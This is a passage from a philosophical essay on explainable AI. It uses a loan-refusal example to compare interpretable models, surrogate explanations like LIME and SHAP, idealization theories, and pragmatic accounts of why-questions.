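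Even a single curve can be hard to interpret. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that in models of this kind, different sets of parts can produce the same predictions. For example, a lender could raise the whole income curve by five points and lower the whole debt curve by five. No score would change, so there is no single answer to how many points Ana got for her income unless the lender fixes a point of comparison.

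### How much accuracy readable models cost

Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from particular projects. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests just as well. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements.

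Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) made a later, broader comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven readable models that add up one curve per input with seven commonly used models. The 20 datasets were tabular, meaning they were arranged in rows and columns, like the data lenders hold. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

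Results from a larger benchmark are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on tabular data, and *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces its October 2026 leaderboard, which covers 99 methods and 51 datasets. One of the leaderboard's measures is the average percentage gap between a method's error and the lowest error on each dataset.

| Method | Gap in June 2025 | Gap in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (readable) | 14.4% | 20.6% |
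| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Top-ranked method | 6.4% | 4.4% |

These are relative gaps in error, so 20.6% doesn't mean 20.6 more mistakes per hundred applicants. The gaps for EBM and XGBoost grew because newer methods achieved lower error. Most of the leading methods in 2026 were tabular foundation models, large networks that developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to new ones.

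How much performance a lender would lose by choosing a readable model depends on what it would use otherwise. Boosted trees are common in finance, and a lender that replaced them with an EBM would lose fairly little on average. One that gave up the best foundation models would lose considerably more. Plain linear models, which are easier to read than an EBM, had a gap of 33.8% in 2026. Researchers are trying to narrow these gaps. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that equalled the black boxes on two datasets, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an attempt to make a foundation model readable.

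The evidence still supports Rudin's claim that there isn't *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but it no longer supports the broader claim that black boxes rarely do better on tabular data. Rudin also stresses that people who can read a model may find and correct mistakes in the data, an advantage that leaderboards don't measure because they compare methods on fixed data. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender would have to try several on its own records.

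### The 2026 call for scientific standards

Several papers from 2026 argue that explainable AI should be held to the standards of science. *Position* (2026) offers researchers a checklist that includes whether their claims are falsifiable and whether they have tested faithfulness in a way that suits the explanation's purpose. It cites counterfactual research as a good example because that research has a precise goal. If a program reported that Ana needed an income of 50, anyone with access to the model could refute the claim by trying 37.

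*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability as standards for interpretation. It rates four families of methods for interpreting neural networks, and none meets all three standards. Attention, which people use to see which parts of an input a network weighted most, was rated worst and failed all three.

Afroogh and colleagues go further and say that explainable AI should supply genuine scientific explanations, with the deductive-nomological model as an example. They argue that it can't do this for complex black boxes, because any explanation simple enough for users to understand won't be faithful to the model. They propose that experts verify a system's outputs, in place of explanations for users.

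But they also want explanations to be grounded in facts about the world, which is a different demand from being true of the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that post hoc explanations can support hypotheses about a phenomenon if there is outside corroboration, but can't show by themselves how the phenomenon is structured. A medical researcher who wants to know what causes a disease needs that outside evidence. Ana doesn't need it to learn why the lender refused her, because her question is about what the lender's model did. Expert verification wouldn't answer her question either, because knowing that a model is reliable overall doesn't explain why it gave her 8 points.

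### Whether opaque models can meet the truth condition

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that nobody can give a true scientific explanation of an opaque model's output. He disputes a paper by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who think complexity never makes anything unexplainable. They would explain a neural network's output by listing every weight and the input, then deducing the output from them. The explanation might be millions of lines long, but it would still be a deduction from true premises.

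Páez replies that a trained network isn't a law. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded statements that merely summarise a finite set of particular facts. Páez thinks a description of a network is that kind of summary, because it lists the weights of one custom-made device. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network counts as a law. The lender's rule is somewhat more general than Páez allows, because it covers people who haven't applied yet. But it holds for only one lender, and only until that lender changes it. This is a problem for Hempel's account more than for the demand for truth. Woodward doesn't require a law, only a generalisation that correctly describes what happens when the inputs change.

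Páez also argues that nobody can verify the explanation. He says that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers, and that many different settings of the weights would predict equally well, so nobody can know which of them produced the output. This seems wrong for a lender that holds its own model, because its engineers can open the file and read every weight. The training data would have allowed other settings, but the engineers can still see which one the lender is running. Verification is a real problem for outsiders such as Ana, who can't open the file.

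His remaining point, which is harder to answer, is that even with all the weights in view, nobody can make sense of how they connect the inputs to the output, because the effect of each input depends on the values of the others. The full deduction would then be true but useless. Hempel could accept this, since he separated what an explanation logically requires from what a person can understand. Páez takes it as a reason to make understanding the goal instead of explanation. A middle course is to give people short statements that someone has checked against the model. For example, someone can confirm that Ana would have got the loan with an income of 37 without understanding a million weights.

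### Mathematical objects and causes

Buijsman raises a different difficulty in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. A machine-learning model may not be the kind of thing that has causes, because it is a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract object that many computers can run. Ana's 8 points follow from 30 − 12 − 10, and nothing causes that calculation to equal 8. If models don't have causes, accounts like Salmon's don't strictly apply to them.

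Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's account but replaces causation with dependence. The output depends on the input in the sense that a different input could have given a different output. Woodward requires a proper intervention to change the chosen variable by itself, override whatever normally determines that variable, and affect the result only through it. Changing Ana's income to 37 in a test run meets these conditions, probably better than a raise would, because a raise might also change her debts. Buijsman also has to explain why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse, since arithmetic works in both directions. He attributes this to the link between the function and the machines that run it.

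This seems right about the model, and it leaves the earlier standards almost unchanged. But Ana asked why the lender refused her, and a refusal can have causes outside the model. Buijsman notes that the function and the running program give the same answers only if the program has no bugs and doesn't malfunction. The inputs can also be wrong. COMPAS has 130 or more inputs, and Rudin points out that with a 1% error rate per input, over half of the completed forms will contain at least one error.

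Suppose Ana earns 38 but a clerk typed 30. Her correct score would have been 38 − 12 − 10 = 16, enough for the loan. A completely accurate explanation of how the lender's model turns an income of 30 into a score of 8 would leave out the typing error that led to her rejection.

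## The view that a false simplification can still explain

Scientists often explain things with models they know are false in some respects, so perhaps the lender can explain Ana's refusal with a simple account that misdescribes its model. Philosophers call a falsehood an idealization when someone introduces it deliberately to make what matters easier to see. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the official map of the London Underground as an everyday example. The map shows tidy lines, though the real tunnels are rarely straight. Besides leaving out the bends, it puts the tunnels in the wrong places, which makes it easier to use. It still has to get the stations and interchanges right.

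### Distorting only what makes no difference

The standard scientific example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, where R is a constant. The law explains why a balloon swells as it rises: the surrounding pressure falls, so the volume grows. But it falsely assumes that gas particles never interact.

Physicists can correct this with a longer equation, the virial equation:

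PV = nRT × (1 + B·(n/V) + C·(n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature, and the extra terms account for interactions between particles. In a thin gas n/V is small, so the extra terms are close to zero and the ideal gas law is almost exactly right. Sullivan argues that the simple law is worth keeping even though physicists have a more accurate one, because it separates what matters from what doesn't. Someone reading the long equation can't immediately see that the interactions hardly affect the balloon. At high pressure the interactions affect the result, so physicists switch to other equations.

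The philosopher Michael Strevens has a general account of such cases, the minimalist view of idealization. On this view, an explanation should contain as few factors as possible and may distort only those that made no difference to the event. A factor made a difference if removing it from the deduction means the event no longer follows.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that the national health institute built in 2021. To simplify the computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. But the distance affects how much of the pollution comes from roads, so the model attributed too much of it to farms, and the cut-off later had to be removed. Both models contain falsehoods, but only the Dutch one was false about something its users needed to know.

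### A simple model of a complicated one

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that LIME works by idealization too. LIME's weighted sum represents the black box as if it added up a few inputs, though the black box usually does something more complicated. As Sullivan reports the argument, LIME still has the features of a minimalist idealization: it simplifies, it identifies the difference-makers, and it focuses on the causal pattern that produced the decision. A lender's model might respond to hundreds of combinations of inputs. If high debt made the difference in a refusal, an explanation that gives debt a large weight and most other inputs none makes that easy to see.

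If Fleisher is right, Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes must be wrong is much weaker, because a false account can still explain. The ideal gas law, for example, is false but still explains how gases behave. An explanation's errors matter only if they concern something that made a difference to the decision.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares simple surrogates, such as short lists of rules, with the toy models that scientists use to understand complex phenomena. The comparison is imperfect because a toy model represents something in the world, whereas a surrogate represents another model. Ana's surrogate could therefore be a good idealization of the lender's model even if that model were very bad at predicting who repays.

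Physicists also have a more accurate theory that shows why they can ignore interactions in a thin gas. Someone using LIME usually has no theory of the black box and can only test whether the weighted sum is close enough. Sullivan similarly objects that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME are meant to achieve without examining whether they achieve it.

### Understanding without strict truth

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) proposes a bigger change. He thinks nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's decisions, so he wants researchers to stop seeking explanations in the traditional sense and aim for understanding instead. Understanding doesn't have to come from true statements. A mechanical model of the solar system, for example, may be better than a written explanation at helping someone see why planets sometimes appear to move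 backwards. What helps also depends on the person. A parole officer who uses a black box won't become a computer scientist, so an account that is clear to its developers may be useless to the officer.

Many philosophers hold that understanding *why* something happened does require truth. Páez discusses an example from Duncan Pritchard, who says that if he believed vandals had burned down his house when faulty wiring did, he clearly wouldn't understand why it burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand why the bridge collapsed.

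Both examples seem right, and they are compatible. The errors in Newtonian physics are far too small to affect a bridge, whereas the wiring determined what happened to the house. So an explanation can apparently contain falsehoods, but it has to be right about what made the difference. Some philosophers similarly hold that only the central beliefs behind someone's understanding need to be true.

Páez borrows "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it is wrong only in irrelevant respects, or because it is wrong only about cases that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Ana's surrogate qualifies because her debt is 12 and the surrogate is wrong only about debts over 20.

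Páez says that a surrogate must be as faithful as possible and that its users must know its limitations. He thinks that LIME and similar methods give people only a functional understanding, in which they know which outputs go with which inputs but not how the model works. He sees settling for that as partly giving up on explaining why the model does what it does, and he prefers simple surrogates for the whole model. Ana's case doesn't clearly favour these, since such a surrogate could also omit the penalty for large debts, as her local one does.

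### Defences from medicine and science

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, think functional understanding is worth having. They quote Páez in support, although he thinks functional understanding is not enough. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw both the system's output and a map of the image regions that had influenced it than when they saw the output alone. With the map, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs.

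This is good evidence that such explanations can be useful, but it doesn't show that they were accurate. A radiologist can use years of training to check the map against the X-ray, and can disregard the system if the map highlights an irrelevant area, such as the patient's shoulder. Ana can't check her letter in this way because she has nothing to compare it with.

Hatherley and colleagues also see no reason to hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard than human experts' explanations. They argue that people rely on experts' explanations even though experts often can't describe how they really reached a judgment. But they concede that giving a reason other than the real one can be a problem. Suppose a manager cites the budget when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. The lack of money may be a good justification, but finding more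 money wouldn't change the decision. An applicant who acted on such a reason would waste her effort.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of post hoc explanations in science under a principle called bounded factivity. Researchers may use an explanation that isn't completely true if they state its limits and test what it suggests. Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes. Researchers have traditionally concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the study's most accurate model relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also drew attention to fat cells. The researchers then measured how far fat cells were from the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that the distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

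Here the explanation supplied a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from the measurements. Oh has since made this distinction clearer in a paper with Helen Jin, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They point out that a test of accuracy compares the model's outputs with what happened to the patients, while a test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Even perfect results on both wouldn't reveal the causes of the disease, because neither test examines them.

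Bounded factivity also lacks measurable criteria, as Oh acknowledges, so it doesn't determine how much error is acceptable or how precisely researchers must state the limits.

### Sullivan's test

Sullivan offers a more detailed way to judge a simplification. She starts with the purpose of the explanation, since a falsehood that is harmless for one purpose can ruin an explanation for another. Next comes the idealization practice, meaning the general way of simplifying and the reasons for thinking it suits the purpose. The values behind a practice are its ideals, which for the minimalist practice are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. Rules turn these ideals into tests that someone can run. Finally, she considers how the explanation is presented to its users, who shouldn't be misled about what it is for or how far it holds.

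An explanation passes if it meets the standard for each of these five parts and the parts fit together. Sullivan calls explanations that fail "deceptive", even when nobody meant to deceive.

She considers three possible rules for the minimalist practice. In her notation, b is the black box and e is the explanation model.

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The two models must always give the same output.
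- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant. Removing them from the full set X must leave the decision unchanged.
- Prob: whichever rule one chooses must hold with a probability above some threshold t.

Map amounts to perfect fidelity, and it ignores which features the explanation picks out. Elimination checks exactly that, one decision at a time.

### Ana applies again

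Suppose the lender's letter gives Ana this surrogate:

score = income − debt − 10 for the flagged postcode

The simplification leaves out the 15-point penalty for debts over 20, but this does no harm if the purpose is to explain Ana's refusal. If the lender's real rule had no such penalty, Ana would still have 8 points and the lender would still refuse her. Leaving the penalty out therefore makes it easier for her to see what did affect the decision.

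A year later Ana earns 50 and owes 22, and she uses the letter to decide whether to apply again.

| Application | Surrogate | Lender's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 − 12 − 10 = 8, refused | 30 − 12 − 10 = 8, refused |
| Second | 50 − 22 − 10 = 18, approved | 50 − 22 − 10 − 15 = 3, refused |

She scores five points lower than the first time, despite a much higher income. The surrogate is the same, but she is now using it to predict a decision that the penalty affects. If the letter had said that the formula holds only for debts up to 20, she could have paid off two thousand first and passed with 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 points.

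A surrogate that included the postcode deduction in its constant would not explain even the first refusal. It would give the same scores but treat the postcode as irrelevant. Without the flag, Ana would have 18 points and get the loan, so the surrogate fails the elimination rule.

Stating the limits brings this view closer to the demand for truth. "Income minus debt minus 10, for debts up to 20" is exactly true of everyone in Ana's postcode within that range, so it is hardly an idealization. A simple formula seldom matches a real black box so exactly. The best weighted sum might be half a point off even for applicants very like Ana. That wouldn't matter for her, because she is seven points short. But for someone with a true score of 14.8, the same error could turn a refusal into an approval, and the surrogate would explain a decision that the lender never made. Somebody would have to check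 each decision separately, which Sullivan counts as a drawback of the elimination rule.

### Why common methods often fail

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort more than they should. They don't satisfy the map rule. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. LIME and SHAP might satisfy a probabilistic version of the rule, which could be enough for an engineer looking for bugs. But Ana wants the actual reason for her refusal, and a reason that is right for most applicants may not be hers.

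The evidence on elimination is less direct, because Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests it. She relies on studies in which tiny changes to an input altered the explanation, or in which researchers hid the most important feature from LIME and SHAP. These studies show that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. Her verdict also depends on the working assumption that the methods are meant to produce minimalist idealizations.

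Sullivan thinks counterfactual explanations are open to this criticism too. Although a program generates them by running the black box itself, somebody still has to choose a few from many, and so decide which differences matter. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. Sullivan thinks this last purpose, called recourse, needs a different idealization from understanding.

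Ana can treat income and debt as independent to understand the lender's model, if the model does, but to plan she has to know how they affect each other in her life. Suppose she takes a job that pays 37, the figure in her letter, but has to borrow three thousand for a car to get there. Her score is then 37 − 15 − 10 = 12 points, and the lender refuses her again. Reliable advice would need a model of such causes and effects, and a survey that Sullivan cites found that most research on recourse isn't aimed at building one.

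Advice about what to change can also leave out the main reason for a decision, because it won't mention anything the person can't change, such as race. Sullivan accepts the omission as long as the lender makes clear that it is recommending a course of action, not explaining its decision. Researchers often confuse the two by testing whether people given this kind of advice understand the model better, when they should be testing whether people find the advice feasible.

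Sullivan also suggests using several simplifications together. Chemists use two models of chemical bonding whose assumptions contradict each other, because each captures something the other misses. An engineer could combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals in the same way and rely less on each. However, the engineer would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, which would take considerable work to develop. Several explanations at once can also confuse people, so this approach probably suits engineers better than applicants.

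Another possibility is that local explanations need their own theory. Scientific idealizations often move from particular cases to general patterns, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one case. Sullivan warns that researchers who propose a new practice must justify it, and that renaming a failure doesn't make it a success.

### Readers who don't know the limits

A physicist knows not to trust the ideal gas law at high pressure. Ana doesn't know that the lender has a penalty for large debts, and nothing in a formula about income and debt would make her suspect one. The comparison with science may therefore seem to fail for applicants like her, who need to know when the formula is unreliable.

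Sullivan agrees that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is idealized, so her test includes how an explanation reaches its users. Páez quotes Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter's warning that a local approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who doesn't understand its limitations.

This is a good objection to sending people a simplification without saying where it fails. It doesn't show that simplifications can't explain, because the lender can tell Ana that this formula stops working at a debt of 20. A general warning that the formula is approximate wouldn't help her much, since she still couldn't judge what a debt of 22 would do.

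The lender has to find the limits of its simplification before it can state them. It has an advantage over physicists because it can test its model on as many invented applications as it likes. If it raised Ana's debt by a thousand at a time, it would notice that the score falls by 16 points instead of one between 20,000 and 21,000. But it couldn't try every combination of hundreds of inputs, so some limits would probably remain unknown. Listing many known limits would also defeat the purpose of simplifying, because it would make the explanation harder to use.

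### Agreeing with everything observed

Another approach is to keep a public record of what a surrogate has got right so far. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, take their standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. He holds that a scientific theory has to be empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable, but doesn't have to be true. In his view, scientists can accept such a theory without believing its claims about what nobody can observe.

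Müller and colleagues apply this to surrogates. They require a surrogate to agree with the black box on every available observation, and its maintainers to revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. The maintainers must also document how they built it, what it covers and how they update it. This is stricter than usual practice, where people accept some disagreement between the surrogate and the black box. But the standard is still weaker than truth, because the surrogate needn't show how the black box reaches its outputs.

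They tried this on a neural network that uses physical measurements to sort abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes by age. Their algorithm uses LIME to pick up to three measurements that mattered for each output. It then groups the cases into boxes, each defined by ranges of those measurements and containing a single class. If a new case falls outside every box, the algorithm stretches a box or adds one. If the case lands in a box of the wrong class, the algorithm breaks up that box and reassigns its contents. After 4,177 observations, the surrogate needed only 20 boxes, and 187 observations (4.5%) had required a change to the boxes. The network was right only 64% of the time on validation data, but this doesn't count against the surrogate, which describes the network's outputs whether or not they are correct.

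A surrogate can still match every recorded output for the wrong reason, as the one that deducted ten points for renting did. Müller and colleagues exclude some of these surrogates by adding other observations, such as LIME's weights, but they don't claim to find how the black box actually reaches its decisions. The lender could exclude the renting surrogate by running an invented application from a homeowner in Ana's postcode through the black box.

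Van Fraassen's standard covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet, whereas Müller and colleagues require agreement only with the observations so far. The difference would matter to Ana if nobody from her postcode had ever owed more than 20, because her surrogate would then agree with every decision on record. Her second application would be the first to contradict it, and the maintainers would add the penalty only after the lender had refused her. A note in the documentation that the record contained no debts over 20 could still have helped her in time.

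## The view that an explanation must answer the question this person asked

An explanation can be accurate about the lender's model and clear about its limits without answering Ana's question. Suppose she wants to know why the lender approved a colleague with the same salary, and the lender tells her what income would have got her the loan. The reply is true, but it doesn't explain why the lender treated them differently. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is an answer to a question, so nobody can judge it without knowing which question the person had in mind.

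### The parts of a why-question

The best-known theory of this kind comes from van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen treats explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, whereas Hempel included only the theory and the fact. The context includes who is asking, what they already accept and what they want to know.

Context matters because one sentence can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why did he choose the apple over the other fruit in the garden?" or "Why did he eat it when he could have handed it back to Eve?" "He was hungry" answers the second question but not the first.

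Van Fraassen therefore identifies a why-question by three things:

- the topic, which is the statement the questioner takes to be true and wants explained
- the contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic
- the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as an event that led up to the topic, a motive or a function

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class. Giving this answer implies that P is true, the other alternatives in X are false, A is true, and A is the kind of reason the questioner wanted.

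Ana's question changes with the contrast class. Suppose the lender approved two of her colleagues, Ben and Carla. Ben has the same income and debt as Ana but lives in an unflagged postcode. Carla has the same postcode and debt as Ana but earns 38.

| Ana's question | Scores | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me? | 8, with a pass mark of 15 | Her income, her debt or her postcode, since a change in any one could have got her the loan |
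| Why did it refuse me rather than Ben? | 8 and 18 | Her postcode |
| Why did it refuse me rather than Carla? | 8 and 16 | Her income |

"You live in a flagged postcode" is true whichever question she asks, but it can't explain why Carla did better, because Carla lives there too.

Some questions have no good answer because of their contrast class. Van Fraassen's example is a man with paresis, a disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. If his mother asks why he has paresis and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If everyone at his country club had untreated syphilis too, that answer doesn't explain why he is the only member with paresis. And if Ana asked why the lender refused her rather than Dev, when it had refused both, the right response would be to tell her that it refused Dev too.

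Ana's two correct feature attributions also answer different questions, "why 8 points rather than 27?" and "why 8 rather than 15?" Whoever picks the point of comparison is choosing a question, perhaps without realising it, and it may not be the one Ana asked.

The relevance relation is easier to overlook. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on probably wants to hear that they are expecting visitors. If they are rewiring the house, he may want to hear about the switch. When Ana asks why her postcode counts against her, she could be asking how the lender's rule uses it, what evidence led the lender to flag it, or what the lender hopes to achieve by flagging it. "It takes ten points off your score" answers only the first question.

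### Choosing between answers

An answer can suit the question and still be a poor one. Van Fraassen judges answers by how likely they are to be true, how strongly they favour the topic over the alternatives, and how they compare with other possible answers. To measure how strongly an answer favours the topic, one has to set aside some of what one knows and see what the answer adds. Ana already knows that the lender refused her, so if she kept that knowledge, no further fact could make her more certain of it.

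If we start from the lender's rule, Ana's income and her debt, her score is either 18 or 8, and "your postcode is flagged" is enough to establish that the lender refuses her. If we start from the rule, her debt and her postcode instead, "your income is 30" establishes it equally well. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor the other theorists he discusses can say much about how to choose the starting facts.

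The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson illustrated the same problem with a fatal road accident. A carriage-builder blames the brakes, and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the turning. The planner treats the brakes as given and imagines the road without shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the opposite. Similarly, a campaigner against postcode scoring would probably treat Ana's income as given, a debt adviser would treat her postcode as given, and both could be right about the model.

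Comparing answers can expose a misleading one. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men because women apply more often to departments that reject more people. Each department admits women and men at about the same rate. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain her rejection until one learns that she applied to study history. Her department "screens off" her sex, meaning that once we know the department, her sex makes no difference to her chances. Similarly, if most people in Ana's postcode rent, renters will have a high refusal rate too. But applicants with the same postcode, income and debt get the same decision whether they rent or own, so her postcode is a better answer than her renting.

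Van Fraassen has less confidence in these tests than in his account of questions, and he gives no formula for combining them.

### Interests and causal history

Hilary Putnam also noticed that a sound deduction can fail to answer the question asked. He imagined a professor found naked in a student dormitory at midnight. One explanation is that he was there, naked, a fraction of a second before midnight, and couldn't have left or dressed in time without moving faster than light. The deduction is sound, but anyone who asks the question wants to know what he was doing there at all. Putnam concluded that explanation is relative to people's interests.

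David Lewis gave interests a smaller role. He thought they affect only which part of an event's causal history people want to hear about, not the history itself. A contrastive question asks for a part that wouldn't have belonged to the history of the alternative. Lewis explained that he had visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash, a university in Melbourne, had invited him. That invitation wouldn't have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. Ana's income is part of the history of her refusal, but Ben had the same income and it is part of the history of his approval, so it can't explain why she was refused and he was approved.

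### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, and highlighted four findings that he thought most AI researchers didn't know about.

People ask contrastive questions (why one thing happened rather than another), often without stating the alternative, which is called the foil. They also think about alternatives when they judge causes. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while asking them to judge what would have happened if two balls hadn't collided, and found that their gaze followed the path one ball would have taken.

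People also rarely want a complete list of causes. They usually give or accept one or two, chosen partly because they are unusual. Someone explaining a house fire mentions the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both, because the oxygen is always there. If only one applicant in fifty has a flagged postcode, and Ana's income and debt are ordinary, most people would probably pick the postcode to explain her refusal.

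Statistics explain less than causes do. If the lender told Ana that people in her postcode miss more payments, she would still want to know why they do.

Finally, explaining is social, because people do it in conversation and adapt what they say to what they think the other person believes. They also expect each other to say enough but not too much, and to keep to the point. Ana needs to hear how the lender counted the 12 thousand she owes, not that she owes it.

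These findings describe what people do and don't show that people should do it. Miller calls the selection biased. An unusual fact may be easy to notice without being the most useful one, and Ana can pay off debt more easily than she can move house. The findings are better evidence about how Ana will interpret an explanation than about which causes it should contain. If the lender mentions only her income, for instance, she will reasonably assume nothing else mattered much.

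### What a good process requires

The pragmatic view implies standards for how the lender explains a decision as well as for what information it gives. The lender should find out what Ana is asking, answer in terms she can follow, and let her ask again.

One way to make an explanation relevant is to start with who wants it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask designers to decide who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. They divide people into developers, operators such as bankers and doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. They match counterfactuals with subjects, operators and validators, and surrogate methods, in which they include SHAP and LIME, with developers and validators. This is a sensible starting point, but Ana's role doesn't determine what she is asking. If she asks how her case differs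 from Ben's, the counterfactual "with an income of 37 you would have been approved" doesn't answer her question. A feature attribution that compares her with Ben would serve her better, because it would show −10 for her postcode and zero for everything else.

Disclosure alone doesn't make a model comprehensible. In *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that an organisation can meet a demand for transparency by publishing information that its audience can't use. The lender's printout of its whole rule, in unexplained letters, would be transparent in this sense. Ordish and colleagues conclude that the standard for explaining a medical model depends on what someone wants explained and why. A researcher studying a disease and a patient deciding on treatment may need different accounts of the same model.

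A simplified explanation can mislead people who don't know its limits, and a full list of limits can overwhelm them. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests giving lay people the simplified explanation and access to an expert who can describe the differences that matter for their goals. Providing an expert costs far more than sending everyone the same letter.

Follow-up questions matter because an explanation usually raises new ones. Ordish and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's observation that children answer every explanation with another "why?" A person can understand why something happened without understanding the explanation itself. For example, Ana can learn that her postcode took ten points off her score without knowing why the lender flagged it. No letter could answer every such question in advance, but the lender could give her someone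 to ask.

### Explanations that don't suit their recipients

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, argue that a good explanation has no single definition, because quality depends on who receives the explanation, what their goal is and the circumstances. They list five purposes: getting people to accept a system, justifying single decisions, revealing mistakes in the system's reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over the long term. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

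Many of their examples come from credit scoring. A lender wastes a rejected applicant's time by sending her the 100 most important features if an extra $200 of income would have got her the loan. A credit officer who gets SHAP values for 20 features and doesn't understand them may ignore a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Some explanations shouldn't be given, such as telling card customers why their payments weren't flagged as fraud. Nobody asked for these explanations, and at a cent each for 100 million payments a day, they would cost the card company a million dollars daily.

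They also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", which applicants can easily confuse. The second question is about Ana's finances and whether she is likely to repay. The lender's rule can't answer it, because the rule might be wrong about her.

Martens and colleagues define a good AI explanation as one that fits well with the recipient's mental model, the person's working picture of how something behaves. Fit can't be enough by itself, because a false explanation may fit Ana's picture of lenders perfectly, as the one about renting would. Martens and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also count unfaithfulness to the AI model as a fault and warn that a doctor may follow bad advice because its explanation agrees with what the doctor already thinks. They leave finding an objective measure of fit to future research.

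### Can anything explain anything?

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that it counts too many answers as explanations. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection in 1987 in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. They ask why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and choose "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as an answer. They argue that someone could invent a relation like this for any two true statements, so almost anything could explain almost anything. With such a relation, the lender could explain its refusal of Ana by telling her that the moon was waning.

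Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this misreads the theory. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". An explanation can therefore draw only on factors that accepted science recognises, and the context determines only which of those are relevant. Astral influence is not one of them, so the right response is to reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon would themselves.

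This answers the example, but it relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from everything else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out. It therefore gives no guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Salmon and Kitcher also hold that pragmatics doesn't make the traditional problems of explanation disappear.

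For the lender's model the gap is easier to fill, because anyone with access can test what is relevant. If the lender reruns Ana's application under a full moon, she still gets 8 points, and if it removes the postcode flag, she gets 18. Ana's interests determine which of the real influences she wants to hear about, but they don't change what affects her score. The pragmatic view seems to need this limit, which comes from the view that an explanation must be true of the model. But the test can't answer every question she might ask, such as why the lender flagged her postcode. To find that out, someone would have to look at the lender's records and talk to its staff.

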